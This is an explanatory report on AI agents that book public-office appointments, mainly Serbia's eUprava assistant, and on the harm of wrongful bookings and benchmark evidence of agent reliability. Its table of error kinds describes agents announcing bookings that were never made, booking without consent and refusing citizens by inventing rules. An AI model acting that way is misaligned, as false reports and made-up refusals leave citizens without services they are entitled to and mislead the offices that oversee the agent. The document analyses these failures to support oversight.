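# AI agents that book government appointments without staff: what can go wrong and how to oversee them

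## How an AI agent books an appointment with a public office

An appointment-booking agent is software that takes a citizen's request in ordinary language, finds a free time in a public office's calendar and reserves it, without any official taking part. Here, *agent* means a system that runs on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and pursues a goal by calling other software. Several governments already offer chatbots that answer questions about public services, but chatbots that also book appointments are much rarer. Serbia opened one for identity cards and passports in early November 2026. The United Kingdom has announced trials, and the United States' federal chatbot so far only gives answers and links.

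An AI agent books appointments through the office's booking system, the calendar software whose record determines which appointments exist. The agent has no calendar of its own, so to check which times are free or reserve one, it has to send the booking system a structured request, known as a tool call, such as "reserve slot 412". A slot is one appointment time at one office for one kind of service.

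Serbia's booking system, eZakazivanje (roughly "e-scheduling"), is older than the agent. Citizens can book up to 60 days ahead for themselves and up to four family members, at 15 minutes a person, and can cancel until 24 hours before the appointment, according to *Brže i lakše do ličnih dokumenata uz novu uslugu eUprave* (2025) on the local news site KruševacGrad. The government's Office for Information Technologies and eGovernment has now added booking to the Digital Assistant on its eUprava portal. Kurir's *Pasoš i lična karta uz pomoć veštačke inteligencije* reports that the Office presents the assistant as another way to use the existing service.

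### From request to confirmation

When Mihailo Jovanović, the Office's director, promised the feature, he gave the example of a citizen who would log in and ask for a time at the nearest police station to replace an identity card and a passport. ATV reported this in *Termine za zamjenu lične karte i pasoša zakazivaće vještačka inteligencija*. His descriptions cover only the citizen's side of what happens next, so an account of how the programs communicate has to rely on how tool-calling agents generally work.

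The language model first turns the sentence into values that a booking system can use: two services, one place and no date, which probably means as early as possible. Like a clerk at a counter, the agent asks when something is missing. Citizens name the city and the police station during the conversation, as Jovanović explained in Biznis Kurir's *Halo, je l' to veštačka inteligencija?*, and they can use everyday words instead of official terms. His example in Novosti's *VI i na eUpravi* was *krštenica*, which the administration calls an extract from the register of births.

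Next, the portal's login system authenticates the person, or establishes who they are, separately from the conversation. Kurir's *Novina u izdavanju pasoša i lične karte u Srbiji* lists three ways to log in: a user name and password, a mobile app called ConsentID, or a qualified electronic certificate. The portal sends the assistant the login status and the reliability of the login. Anyone can ask the assistant for information without logging in, but booking requires a login, Jovanović said in TV Kikinda's *E-zakazivanje termina za ličnu kartu ili pasoš uz asistenciju Digitalnog asistenta*. When clerks took bookings, they looked at an identity card or, on the telephone, just took down a name.

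According to EID Portal's *Who is an eCitizen?*, the account is open to Serbian citizens over 16 who hold a valid biometric identity card or passport, so somebody whose papers have all expired may be unable to open the account used to book replacements. Authorisation, meaning what a person or an agent acting for them may do, is separate from identity. It becomes an issue as soon as somebody books for a relative, which the Serbian service allows.

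Booking systems without AI can also use login checks of this kind. On 22 June 2026, Ukraine's passport centres, which use ordinary booking software, began requiring anyone joining their electronic queue to verify their identity through the BankID system. Their operator wanted to stop speculation in slots, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The “Passport Service” has changed the rules for signing up* (2026).

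The agent must then match the request to a service, and some people who ask for an appointment do not need one. Serbians, for example, can replace a driving licence online without visiting the police station. A good clerk would tell them this before booking an appointment, but an agent will do so only if its developers have supplied the rule and the model applies it.

Once the service is settled, the agent sends a tool call asking for free slots, and the booking system returns a list. This step doesn't change the calendar, so errors are still easy to fix. The list covers only stations where the Interior Ministry has made slots available for online booking, as the Office for IT and eGovernment explains in *Personal documents*. The list can also become outdated, because another citizen may take a slot before the agent reserves it, which could not happen when one clerk kept the only diary.

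The Serbian assistant offers the first free slot, and the citizen can ask for another if the date does not suit. A web calendar usually displays many free times at once, whereas the assistant picks the one the citizen sees. Someone willing to travel to the next town for an earlier date may never learn that there was one. Clerks also offered times one by one, but many of them knew which neighbouring office was quiet.

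The citizen has to confirm an appointment before the agent reserves it. On a web form, they click a button beside the date. In a conversation, they may type a reply, which can be ambiguous, such as "fine, unless there's something later". In the Serbian sequence, the user confirms the booking and no other person approves it. *Human in the loop* is the usual term for an arrangement in which a person must approve an action before it takes effect. The term tends to suggest a member of staff, but here the person is the applicant.

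The agent then sends the tool call that reserves the slot. The booking system checks that the slot is still free, records the appointment and returns either a success message or an error. The appointment exists because of that record. The language model generates the chat messages separately, so a message such as "you're booked" can be wrong. When clerks made bookings, they entered the appointment and announced it at almost the same time, so what they said rarely differed from the record.

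The last step is the confirmation, which gives the citizen the time, place and conditions of the appointment. The Serbian portal sends it by email and also lists the appointment under "Moje aktivnosti" ("My activities"). A reminder follows 24 hours before the visit. If the cancellation rule of 2025 still holds, the reminder arrives just as the right to cancel runs out, so a citizen who notices a wrong date only then can no longer cancel. The assistant can also direct the user to the ePlati payment system to create a payment slip for the document fee. Officials become involved again at the police counter, and the Interior Ministry still processes the application and decides on it.

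Mistakes can happen at any of these points. A *wrongful booking* is a booking, change, cancellation or refusal that the citizen did not validly ask for or that the office's rules do not allow. An agent that cannot finish the job needs to transfer the conversation or case to a member of staff, which is called a *handoff*. Kurir mentions no handoff in its account of the Serbian launch.

### What separates an agent from a form or a phone menu

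Serbians could book appointments online without an official long before the agent was introduced, since e-scheduling was among the first services on the portal. The agent takes over the citizen's own search through the menus.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. An ordinary web form is hand-coded. Programmers wrote every rule, and the fields limit what anyone can enter. For example, a drop-down list offers only services that exist, and a date picker can leave out Sundays. A fixed phone menu allows even fewer choices, with one key for passports and another for identity cards. Both are tiresome to use, but two people who make the same entries under the same conditions get the same result, and an auditor can trace why.

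An agent lets people request an appointment in their own words. A language model interprets the request and chooses the tool call and its values, without a programmer having written a rule for that particular sentence. This helps people considerably when they don't know how the state has organized its website. Jovanović conceded that citizens often could not find their way among so many services. According to his figures, reported by the Serbian outlet Alo, the assistant had 357,000 conversations before booking was added, half of them searches for content or services. But relying on the model's interpretation also introduces a new source of error. If the model takes "a passport for my son" to mean the parent's own passport, the booking system may still accept the resulting tool call as valid.

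The harm a misreading can do depends on where the rules are enforced. If the booking system enforces the 60-day limit, a misunderstanding in the conversation can't produce an appointment on day 61. If the limit appears only in the language model's written instructions, a misunderstanding could lead to such a booking. Hand-coded rules can also cause harm, though an auditor can at least read and challenge them. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women who took maternity leave.

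The history of Serbia's assistant suggests that it is an agent in this sense. In 2025 it only gave information, using a model from OpenAI, and Jovanović announced a second phase in which it would carry out actions such as booking appointments and filling in forms, as Dnevnik reported in *НОВИНА НА ПОРТАЛУ Е-УПРАВЕ*. But from the outside, a language model that chooses its own tool calls can look the same as a fixed script that uses a language model to handle the user's input, and the launch coverage does not show which one Serbia has built. Academic research has a similar problem, as 41% of the public-administration papers that Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed drew conclusions more general than the system under study could support.

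### The state's agent and the citizen's agent

The Serbian assistant belongs to the state. The Office runs it inside its own portal, where the assistant can check whether a citizen is logged in and use the booking service, and the Office can correct it or switch it off. A citizen could also use a private company's assistant, or a relative or a paid firm could run one on the citizen's behalf. Unless the public office opens an interface for such an outside agent, the agent has to use the public website as a person would, filling in the form and logging in as the citizen, and the public office may not be able to tell it from a human visitor.

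In August 2025, the UK government's press release *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* proposed a government-built agent that could update the address on a digital driving licence or register somebody with a new doctor. It also cited private companies' agents that book flights and restaurants.

A citizen's agent follows the citizen's instructions, and may check for an earlier passport appointment every few seconds if nothing stops it. The state's agent follows the instructions of the passport office, which owes everyone in the queue the same treatment. A government that runs the agent can also store the conversation with the booking, while a private agent's conversation normally stays with a company the office has no contract with.

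### What is live and what governments have announced

Of the Serbian, British and American services, only Serbia's books appointments now. Jovanović had promised the feature for the end of September 2026, and it arrived about a month late. Appointment booking is the first service the portal offers through conversation, and he wants all of its more than 150 services to follow. He named birth and citizenship certificates, driving licences, and enrolment in kindergartens and schools, and said the next kindergarten enrolment opens in February.

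The figures so far are weak evidence of how well booking works. TV Kikinda quotes Jovanović as saying the assistant has about 10,000 conversations a week, but these cover every topic. In a weekly report from before the assistant could book anything, 77% of users rated it positively. All these figures come from the Office that runs the service. None covers completed bookings, failed bookings or complaints, and the coverage of the launch cites no independent evaluation.

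Serbia may not be the only example. Ukraine's Diia.AI, which opened as a public beta, provides some services inside the chat, according to UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*. An office that reportedly "uses AI" does not necessarily have an agent that books appointments. California's Department of Motor Vehicles uses AI to reduce waiting times, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Anthropic partners with California to expand AI use by government workers* (2026), but the article describes no agent that books visits there.

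The British government's plans are the most explicit about appointments, but it is still some way from having an agent that books them. In a 2025 press release, it named form-filling and booking among the tasks for agents, invited AI companies to help build a prototype over six to twelve months, and gave late 2027 as the earliest date for a national rollout, provided each stage succeeds. Use would be optional. The government then chose Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant starts with job seekers, giving career advice and directing people to the right service. Anthropic calls it an agentic system, but the company's announcement does not mention booking. FutureScot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported that the pilot would begin later in 2026.

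GOV.UK Chat, which the public can already use, is a separate product. The Government Digital Service, which builds it, has said that it is exploring simple transactions, with Diia.AI as an inspiration, and handoffs to departments' own support staff. By 1 July 2026 the chat was live in the GOV.UK app, and the team was still "exploring" agentic AI (Cummings, 2026, *GOV.UK app*). In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service reported that some people in the website pilot got no answer because of how they had phrased their question. A booking agent would have to handle the same phrasing with more at stake.

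America.gov opened on 29 September 2026. Its homepage invites questions about anything from a campsite in a national park to a child's passport, and the chatbot replies with information and directions to the relevant service, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. A person who asks how to book the campsite therefore still has to book it themselves. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026) reports that an executive order requires agencies to connect online services with more than 100,000 users a year. Login.gov, the existing federal sign-in service, will handle identity. Biometric Update's *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions* describes it as a layer underneath the chat, which resembles the Serbian arrangement.

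In November, FedScoop still called America.gov mainly a switchboard, and sources differ somewhat on when people will be able to complete transactions there. ExecutiveGov reports that passport renewal and Medicare enrolment will move onto the platform later in 2026, while Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* puts Medicare enrolment and passport applications in 2027. In an interview covered in FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?*, Mary Bati, chief information officer of the studio that built the site, said she expected online applications for first passports to start in December 2026 and to reach most Americans by the end of 2027. Dille (2026), in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*, says people will reach the pilot through the chatbot. But AFAR's *New Passport Agencies Are Coming to These 6 U.S. Cities* (2026) says the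 pilot is already running for certain applicants.

None of the American passport plans involves an AI agent that books appointments. First-time applicants now have to appear in person at a post office, library or similar place, and the State Department wants to eliminate that visit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised "no appointment, no line", in IANS's *First US passport to go fully online* (2026). Where an online check would work as well as the visit, eliminating the visit is better than automating the booking. Some people will still apply in person, since the State Department is also opening six new passport agencies for those who need to travel urgently.

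## Is booking an appointment a low-risk task?

When a Serbian citizen books a passport appointment through the Digital Assistant, no member of staff looks at the booking. For a passport that seems reasonable, because somebody who ends up with the wrong day can usually pick another. The argument for leaving staff out of other bookings as well has four premises:

1. Booking follows fixed rules that software can apply.
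2. A mistake costs the citizen little.
3. The citizen or the office can undo a mistake.
4. The citizen will notice a mistake.

If all four are true, a clerk who approved every booking would find few errors, and citizens would have caught most of those themselves.

### The case for leaving staff out

The premises don't have to be true every time, because when one fails, another can still limit the harm. Suppose an agent misreads "Thursday" as "Tuesday". The booking system accepts the request because Tuesday is a valid day, but the citizen sees the error in the confirmation and asks for another slot, losing a few minutes.

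A fair assessment also compares the agent with the service people get now, which is often poor. People queue at a counter or ring a number that nobody answers, and some give up without an appointment, which no error log records. Counters and phone lines are also usually open only during office hours. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions kept its benefit helplines closed at weekends even after a cyber-attack took its online services down in November 2026. An agent that sometimes picks the wrong day but answers on a Sunday night may serve people better than a careful clerk they cannot reach. How much better depends on how many callers give up today and how many of them could book by chat.

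Staff approval would cancel much of this gain. A request made on Sunday night would have to wait until Monday, and somebody else might take the slot in the meantime. Approval wouldn't prevent every mistake, since clerks also get dates wrong, and they would spend the morning approving routine passport visits instead of helping people with difficult cases.

In *Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, Ommundsen, who heads digital inclusion at the World Economic Forum, lists appointment management among the high-volume, rule-based functions where agents can help citizens fairly quickly and "without excessive risk". Ommundsen says early successes of this kind give public bodies the confidence to take on harder problems.

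### How the World Economic Forum scored appointments

Ommundsen's article summarises *Making Agentic AI Work for Government*, a report the World Economic Forum published with the consultancy Capgemini in April 2026. The report scores 70 government "functions", meaning recurring activities that many departments share, such as calculating benefits or issuing licences. "Service appointment and queue management" ranks fourth, behind cybersecurity monitoring, public information and computer system monitoring.

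Each function gets a readiness score, which is its potential minus its complexity. Potential is the average of three ratings from 1 to 4:

- whether software can do the work without human judgement
- whether the work needs an agent, or whether simpler software would do
- whether the work is frequent or important enough to justify the investment.

Complexity is the average of two other scores, each the average of three ratings. The score for implementation challenges covers data quality, the difficulty of connecting existing systems, and likely resistance from staff. The score for risk and ethical impact covers possible bias or harm, the severity and reversibility of errors, and the sensitivity of the personal data.

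The appendix scores appointments at 3.33 for potential, 1.00 for implementation and 1.67 for risk. These scores give a complexity of about 1.33 and a readiness of 2.00. The implementation score is the lowest possible, so the scorers expected hardly any trouble with data, integration or staff. This looks optimistic, since an agent can only book at offices that have put their slots online.

The consequences of an error have little effect on the ranking. They are one of six ratings behind the complexity score, and the appendix does not list that rating separately. A risk score of 1.67 means that three ratings add up to five, so the scorers must have rated the consequences of a booking error 1, 2 or 3. If they had given a 4, the maximum, the readiness score would have fallen to between 1.50 and 1.83. At worst, appointments would have dropped from the top ten to the top of the middle group, tied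 with benefit calculation. Cybersecurity monitoring ranks first despite a risk score of 2.67. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to where an agent would be useful and easy to install, but a poor measure of how much harm a wrong booking can do.

It also gives all appointments a single score. The Forum describes its scores as global estimates of typical conditions and tells governments to redo them with local knowledge. A mistake with a typical appointment may well be harmless, but a score based on typical conditions hides the few appointments where a mistake does harm.

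A team of experts in agentic AI and public-sector operations did the scoring, and practitioners and public-sector specialists reviewed it. The scores are therefore informed opinion, not counts of errors in live services. The Forum doesn't name the scorers, but it thanks the people it consulted, who include government officials, World Bank staff and employees of companies such as Salesforce, ServiceNow and Scale AI. No organisation of benefit claimants, migrants or tenants appears among them.

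The report is more cautious than Ommundsen's summary. It recommends early deployment only with "robust safeguards" and warns that none of the four highest-ranked functions "should be treated as low-stakes in practice". It does not specify which appointments have the highest stakes.

A citizen whose booking is wrong may need to complain, and "complaint intake and resolution" ranks 39th. It scores 3.00 for potential, 2.33 for implementation and 2.00 for risk, giving it a readiness of about 0.83. That puts it in the low-readiness group, where the Forum advises governments to monitor and test before they deploy. More than half of the gap between complaints and appointments comes from implementation, because complaints are harder to connect to existing systems and data. A government that followed the ranking would automate booking early and complaints much later. This need not be bad, since people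 with complaints often want to deal with a person. But faster booking could produce more complaints, and the office would still need enough staff to handle them.

### Five appointments

The premises are easier to judge against particular appointments than against an average:

- a passport renewal with months to spare
- an interview at a British Jobcentre, where absence can cut a claimant's benefit
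- a residence-permit renewal a few days before the permit expires
- a hearing in a United States immigration court
- an interview at a housing office for somebody about to lose their home.

The passport, permit and housing cases are hypothetical. The harm in the benefit interview and court hearing cases has long been documented, but officials and ordinary software caused it, not AI agents. In both cases the authority sets the date, so an agent would only tell people about an appointment or ask for a different one. The record still shows what happens to people when their date doesn't match the office's.

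### Does booking follow fixed rules?

For the passport, it largely does. Software can apply a limit such as Serbia's 60-day booking window more reliably than a tired clerk.

A residence-permit office may have equally simple calendar rules, but the date that matters most to the applicant, the permit's expiry date, isn't in the calendar. An agent that offers the first free slot, as Serbia's does, could book an appointment four days after the permit expires without breaking any booking rule. To avoid this, the agent would have to ask for the expiry date and account for the consequences of booking after it.

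Housing appointments are harder still, because someone has to judge how urgent the case is. "My landlord wants me out" might mean in three months or tonight. A clerk would hear the difference or ask. An agent might ask too, but the calendar's rules don't determine how to classify the answer.

British benefit rules deliberately leave room for judgement about attendance. The Public Law Project's *Sanctionable Failures* (2025) explains that claimants who miss an interview avoid a penalty if they had a "good reason", which the law does not define. The claimant's work coach, the Jobcentre official who handles the case, can accept reasons on a set list. A separate decision-maker considers any other reason, and also takes over if the coach has already accepted the claimant's excuses three times. An agent could reschedule an interview in seconds, but it could not promise a claimant that missing one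 would have no consequences.

Errors in scheduling American immigration hearings are a point in favour of automation. In June 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Pereira v. Sessions* that the government must put a real court date in the notice that orders an immigrant to appear. Officials broke this clear rule. Mother Jones' *DHS Caused Hundreds of Immigrants to Show Up Thursday* reports that lawyers began to see notices for 31 September, which does not exist, and for midnight, when the courts are closed. Other notices gave a possible date, but the Department of Homeland Security had not told the court to expect anyone. Software that had to reserve a time in the court's own calendar before printing a notice would have rejected all of these dates.

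### Does a mistake cost little?

A wrong passport appointment costs a wasted trip and perhaps a day's pay. With months to spare, nothing else depends on it.

A missed benefit interview can cost much more. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age, and many claimants have to attend interviews to keep it. If they miss one, DWP can impose a *sanction*, a cut in payments for a set time. Claimants normally lose their entire standard allowance, but those aged 16 or 17, and those whose only duty is to attend appointments, lose 40% of it.

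These cuts are common. *Benefit Sanctions Statistics* (Webster, 2026), an analysis of official data, reports that DWP imposed 629,249 sanctions on 472,983 people in the year to the end of October 2025. About 112,000 of those people received more than one. DWP's *Benefit Sanctions statistics to May 2025* reports that 5.3% of claimants who could be sanctioned were under a sanction that month.

Officially, 90.1% of the sanctions in October 2025 were for missing an interview or not taking part in one. Webster thinks this share is misleading. It jumped from 72.7% to 94.8% within two months in late 2018, possibly because staff began to record missed interviews, as these are simpler to prove than other failures. But even at 70%, roughly the share when Universal Credit began, missed interviews would account for about 440,000 sanctions a year.

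These figures show how much money a claimant can lose by missing an interview and how often DWP imposes the penalty, but not how many claimants stayed away because they had the wrong date. They are therefore not enough to predict how many sanctions a faulty booking agent would cause. Amnesty International UK, which campaigns against the sanctions, claims that some people lost income over appointments that the Jobcentre had cancelled.

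The sums are large for the people concerned. Public Law Project, a legal charity, studied 119 sanctions in Birmingham and Coventry. Webster reports that the median sanction for single claimants over 25 in this sample was £524, compared with a median court fine of £283. Claimants told the researchers that they had gone into debt or used food banks.

If an immigrant misses a court hearing, even by mistake, the judge can order their removal in their absence, and officers can then detain and deport them, according to NPR's *Hidden tribunals*. NPR reported in September 2026 that the government had moved hearings around Washington to new locations, often at a few days' notice. A lawyer who attended one session said the judge ordered several people deported for not appearing. In Baltimore, the rate at which judges ordered immigrants without lawyers removed in their absence rose from 54% in January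 to 73% in June, though these figures do not separate people who never received a notice from those who chose to stay away.

Government mistakes were already causing people to miss hearings before these changes. The legal aid group NYLAG (2023) found that asylum seekers in New York who intended to come to court received removal orders because of such mistakes. Some had flawed hearing notices, and others reached the court building at 26 Federal Plaza but government employees or contractors would not let them in.

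The harm from a late permit appointment depends on national law. A late visit may not matter in a country where applying online before the expiry date keeps the old permit valid. But if the application counts only from the visit, the applicant could lose the right to work, or even to be in the country. Someone who needs housing tonight may have to sleep outside if the interview is next week.

### Can the citizen or the office undo it?

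Rebooking an appointment takes seconds if another slot is free, but it does not restore anything the citizen lost in the meantime. In the passport case, the citizen has not yet lost anything important, so a new booking fully fixes the mistake.

The British benefit system allows mistakes to be corrected at several stages. After a missed interview, the claimant should receive a request in their online account and has seven days to explain. If DWP still imposes a sanction, the claimant must first ask the department to review its decision and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. Public Law Project found that claimants won 31 of the 36 cases (86%) that ended at the appeal stage. The sample is small, and all the claimants had help from a law centre, so the rate for other claimants could be quite different. DWP publishes no figures on Universal Credit sanction appeals that would settle the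 question.

Winning also took a long time. Most claimants who won had already gone without the money for weeks, and a later repayment did not make up for the hardship. The median sanction in the sample lasted 35 days. A sanction that DWP calls "low-level" can last longer than a more serious one, because it runs until the claimant does what they had failed to do, and then for a further fixed period. In the sample, the period before compliance lasted a median of 26 days, and 132 days in one case. If the claimant has to attend a new interview to comply, a slow or wrong rebooking makes the sanction longer.

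The cyber-attack of November 2026 showed how this safeguard can fail. Jacob Dwight, a 21-year-old from Stockport, had missed a meeting and could not log in to explain why. He feared losing a quarter of his income, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack*. DWP announced that it would not sanction anybody who missed an appointment because of the attack, although earlier sanctions would stand. The department could therefore prevent the loss once it accepted that the claimant was not at fault. It could adopt the same rule for a booking agent's errors, but claimants would need a way to prove that the agent had given them the wrong date.

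The harm from a removal order may be irreversible, because even if a court later reopens the case, the person may already be in detention or in another country. A new housing interview can still get somebody a room, but only after they have spent nights outside. A residence-permit holder has a few days in which an earlier appointment would fix the problem. After that, a correction depends on whether the immigration authority accepts that the delay was not the holder's fault.

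### Will the citizen notice?

People notice a mistake when they know the right answer. Someone who asked for a passport appointment on Thursday will probably see that the confirmation is for Tuesday. If they overlook it, they will find out at the counter, with plenty of time left to correct it.

Immigrants given false court dates have gone to court without knowing that they had no hearing. Texas Standard's *ICE notices with fake court dates strain overloaded immigration courts* describes how a court turned away more than a dozen workers in September 2018 because they were not in its records. Immigration officers had detained them in a raid in Texas and given them the date. CNN's *100+ immigrants waited in line in 10 cities for court dates* (2018) reports that on 31 October, more than 100 people in at least ten cities came to court for hearings that nobody had scheduled. By the American Immigration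 Lawyers Association's (AILA) count, more than 1,000 people did so on 31 January 2019, and some had driven for hours.

Immigration lawyers had learned to check the dates on hearing notices with the court. People without a lawyer did not know to do this, as one lawyer explained in the ABA Journal's *Hundreds of immigrants show up for hearings that never got scheduled*. The notices were official, so recipients had no reason to doubt them. A confirmation from a government's AI booking agent would look just as trustworthy.

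These people lost a day. Not knowing about a real hearing is far more dangerous, and it is harder to notice because there is no message to check. NPR spoke to one immigrant whose December hearing the court had moved forward to 2 September, at a different location. The immigrant received no letter, but MigraConnect, an app some people use to follow their cases, showed the change two weeks ahead. Another woman learned of a similar change only because she contacted a lawyer the day before, and the lawyer rang the court.

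A Universal Credit claimant usually receives an interview date as a task in their online account. They can notice a change by logging in, but someone who has already written down the old date has little reason to check. They may first learn of the problem when they are asked to explain why they missed the interview.

In the permit and housing cases, the booking could do harm even if the confirmation correctly showed a real time at the right office. The permit holder would notice the problem only by comparing the appointment date with the permit's expiry date. The housing applicant may not know that the office has faster appointments for emergencies, and so would have no reason to suspect that the agent had filed the request as routine.

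Only the passport renewal satisfies all four premises. The table lists the five appointments from smallest to largest loss. The order of the middle three is debatable because it depends on national law and on the person's savings and family support.

| Appointment | Size of loss | Time left to correct the mistake | Would the citizen notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport renewal with months to spare | A wasted trip, perhaps a day's pay | Weeks or months | Probably, from the confirmation or at the counter |
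| Benefit interview | Usually the whole standard allowance, often for several weeks | Until the interview, then seven days to explain | Only by checking the online account, and possibly not before the interview |
| Residence-permit renewal days before expiry | In some countries, the right to work or stay | A few days | Only by comparing the appointment with the expiry date |
| Urgent housing interview | One or more nights without shelter | Hours | Often not, because a routine appointment looks valid |
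| Immigration court hearing | A removal order, detention and deportation | Until the hearing, sometimes only a day or two after the person learns of it | Often not without a lawyer or a case-tracking app |

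## Wrongful bookings: kinds, causes and frequency

A wrongful booking is a result that the citizen did not validly ask for or that the office's rules do not allow. An agent can cause one by choosing the wrong date, booking for the wrong person, cancelling an appointment somebody needed, or announcing an appointment that does not exist. The last case counts because the citizen asked for a booking and did not get one.

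Some harmful bookings don't meet the definition of a wrongful booking. For example, a permit holder may ask for the first free slot, and the agent may book it, but the slot falls after the permit expires. An office that counts only wrongful bookings will miss this harm.

### Eight kinds of error

The causes in the table are the likely ones, judging by how agents work and how they fail in tests.

| Kind | Example | Usual cause | When the citizen can notice |
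|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | A daughter asks for an appointment for her mother and gets one in her own name | The agent assumes that the logged-in user is the applicant, or mishears a name on the telephone | On reading the confirmation, if it names the applicant |
| Wrong service | A taxi driver asks to renew "my licence" and gets an appointment for an ordinary driving licence | One everyday word fits several official services | Often only at the counter |
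| Wrong time or office | On a Thursday, somebody asks for "next Friday", meaning the following week, and gets tomorrow | Dates and place names can be ambiguous | On reading the confirmation |
| No valid consent | Somebody asks whether Monday is free, and the agent books Monday | The agent treats a question as a yes | When an unexpected confirmation arrives |
| Duplicate | A citizen has two appointments for one passport | The agent repeats a request after losing the reply, or the citizen starts again in a new chat | On checking the list of appointments |
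| Confirmed but not in the calendar | The agent writes "you're booked", but the booking system has no record | The model announces success without a successful tool call | Usually on the day, unless they wonder why no email came |
| Wrongful cancellation | Somebody with two appointments cancels one, and the agent cancels the other | The agent loses track of which appointment the citizen meant | At once if the office sends a notice, otherwise on the day |
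| Wrongful refusal | The agent tells a citizen that they cannot apply at this office, although they can | The agent misreads a rule or invents one | Possibly never |

A confirmation reveals a mistake only if it includes the detail that is wrong and the citizen understands it. A date is easy to understand, but the official name of a service may mean nothing to the taxi driver, who will assume that the office has used the right one.

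Two of these errors are also hard for the office to find, because neither a wrongful refusal nor an appointment that the agent only claimed to have made leaves an entry in the calendar. To find them, an auditor has to compare the conversations with the booking record. A citizen who was promised an appointment that doesn't exist will at least turn up and complain, but one who was wrongly refused may give up, so complaints are a particularly poor guide to the number of refusals.

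### How τ-bench tests an agent

Most published evidence on how often agents make such mistakes comes from simulations. Much of it builds on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the AI company Sierra. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *τ-bench* simulates an airline and an online shop, each with a database, a set of tools and several pages of written rules. The airline has 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent can make, change or cancel reservations.

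A second language model plays the customer. Its instructions, which the agent cannot see, describe who the customer is and what they want. The researchers worded these instructions so that the rules allow only one correct outcome. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The rules forbid this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one. After the conversation, a program passes the agent only if the database matches the correct outcome and the agent gave the customer the information they needed.

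Comparing the final database with the expected one catches a booking for the wrong person or the wrong day, but it can miss a booking made without valid consent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it makes the right change before the customer has agreed to it, because the final database is the same.

In 2024, the best of the twelve models was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which completed 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. Those scores are now history, but the reasons for the failures are still useful. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed shop conversations in which the agent was at fault:

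- In 55% of them, the agent called a tool with a wrong value or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information.
- In 25%, it made the wrong decision, often because it had not followed a rule.
- In 19%, it dealt with only part of the request.

One customer wanted to exchange two items from the same order. The rules allowed only one exchange per order, so the agent should have put both items into a single request. Instead, it exchanged one immediately, and the other could no longer be exchanged. A parent who asks for appointments for two children could similarly lose the second appointment if the office allows only one booking per conversation.

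Yao and colleagues also removed the written rules from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's score fell by 4 points on the shop tasks and by 22 points on the airline tasks. The shop's rules were close to common sense, so the agent could often guess them. A good score on common-sense rules is therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow an unusual one, such as a rule that a child's passport application needs both parents at the counter.

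### Why one success is not enough

An office can't tell from an average success rate whether two citizens with the same request will get the same result. To measure this consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over all tasks.

To estimate it for one task, they run the task n times and count the successes, c. They then divide the number of ways to choose k successes by the number of ways to choose any k attempts:

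pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts, both attempts succeed in 28 of the 45 possible pairs. Its pass^2 is therefore 28/45, or 62%, although its success rate on single attempts is 80%.

Even if an agent has a 98% chance of success on each attempt, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of eight citizens making the same request gets the wrong result. The chance that all eight get the right result is 0.98 to the power of eight, or about 85%.

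This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally difficult, which gives the lowest pass^k for any given average. If an agent always succeeds at 98 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other two, its average is still 98%, but pass^8 is also 98%, because repeating a task never changes the result. If the agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and succeeds 96% of the time at the other half, its average is again 98%, and pass^8 is about 86%.

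GPT-4o's average success rate on the shop tasks was 61%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of them. Yao and colleagues measured just under 25%, so the model must have been much more reliable at some tasks than at others.

An office with a 2% failure rate would want to know whether the failures are random or consistent. After a random failure, a citizen who tries again will probably succeed. But if the agent fails for everybody with two surnames, trying again is useless, and the same people lose out every time. Consistent failures are also easier to find in testing, though, and the office can send those requests to staff.

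### Newer results, in writing and by voice

Text agents have improved much since 2024. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, working by text, completed 85% of 278 tasks, including 83% of the airline tasks. The tasks come from τ²-bench, a successor to the original benchmark that adds tasks set at a telephone company. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so today's agents may do better.

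A failed task is also not necessarily a wrongful booking. Sometimes the agent gives up, which is a nuisance, but the customer knows that nothing has happened and can still ring the office. The benchmark gives a score of zero both for giving up and for cancelling the wrong flight, although an office would much prefer an agent that gives up.

Another successor, τ-trait, varies the personality and behaviour of the simulated customers, which probably makes them closer to the mix of people who contact a public office. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, τ-trait has 218 tasks and adds telecommunications and telehealth. Only 20 of the tasks concern telehealth.

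Agents that talk on the telephone do much worse than agents that write. Ray and colleagues gave the same 278 tasks to voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI. With clear audio and American accents, the agents completed between 31% and 51% of the tasks. With background noise, interruptions and a variety of accents, they completed between 26% and 38%. On the retail tasks, accents alone lowered the completion rate by 18 percentage points for xAI's agent and by one point for Google's, so the choice of supplier is partly a question of fairness.

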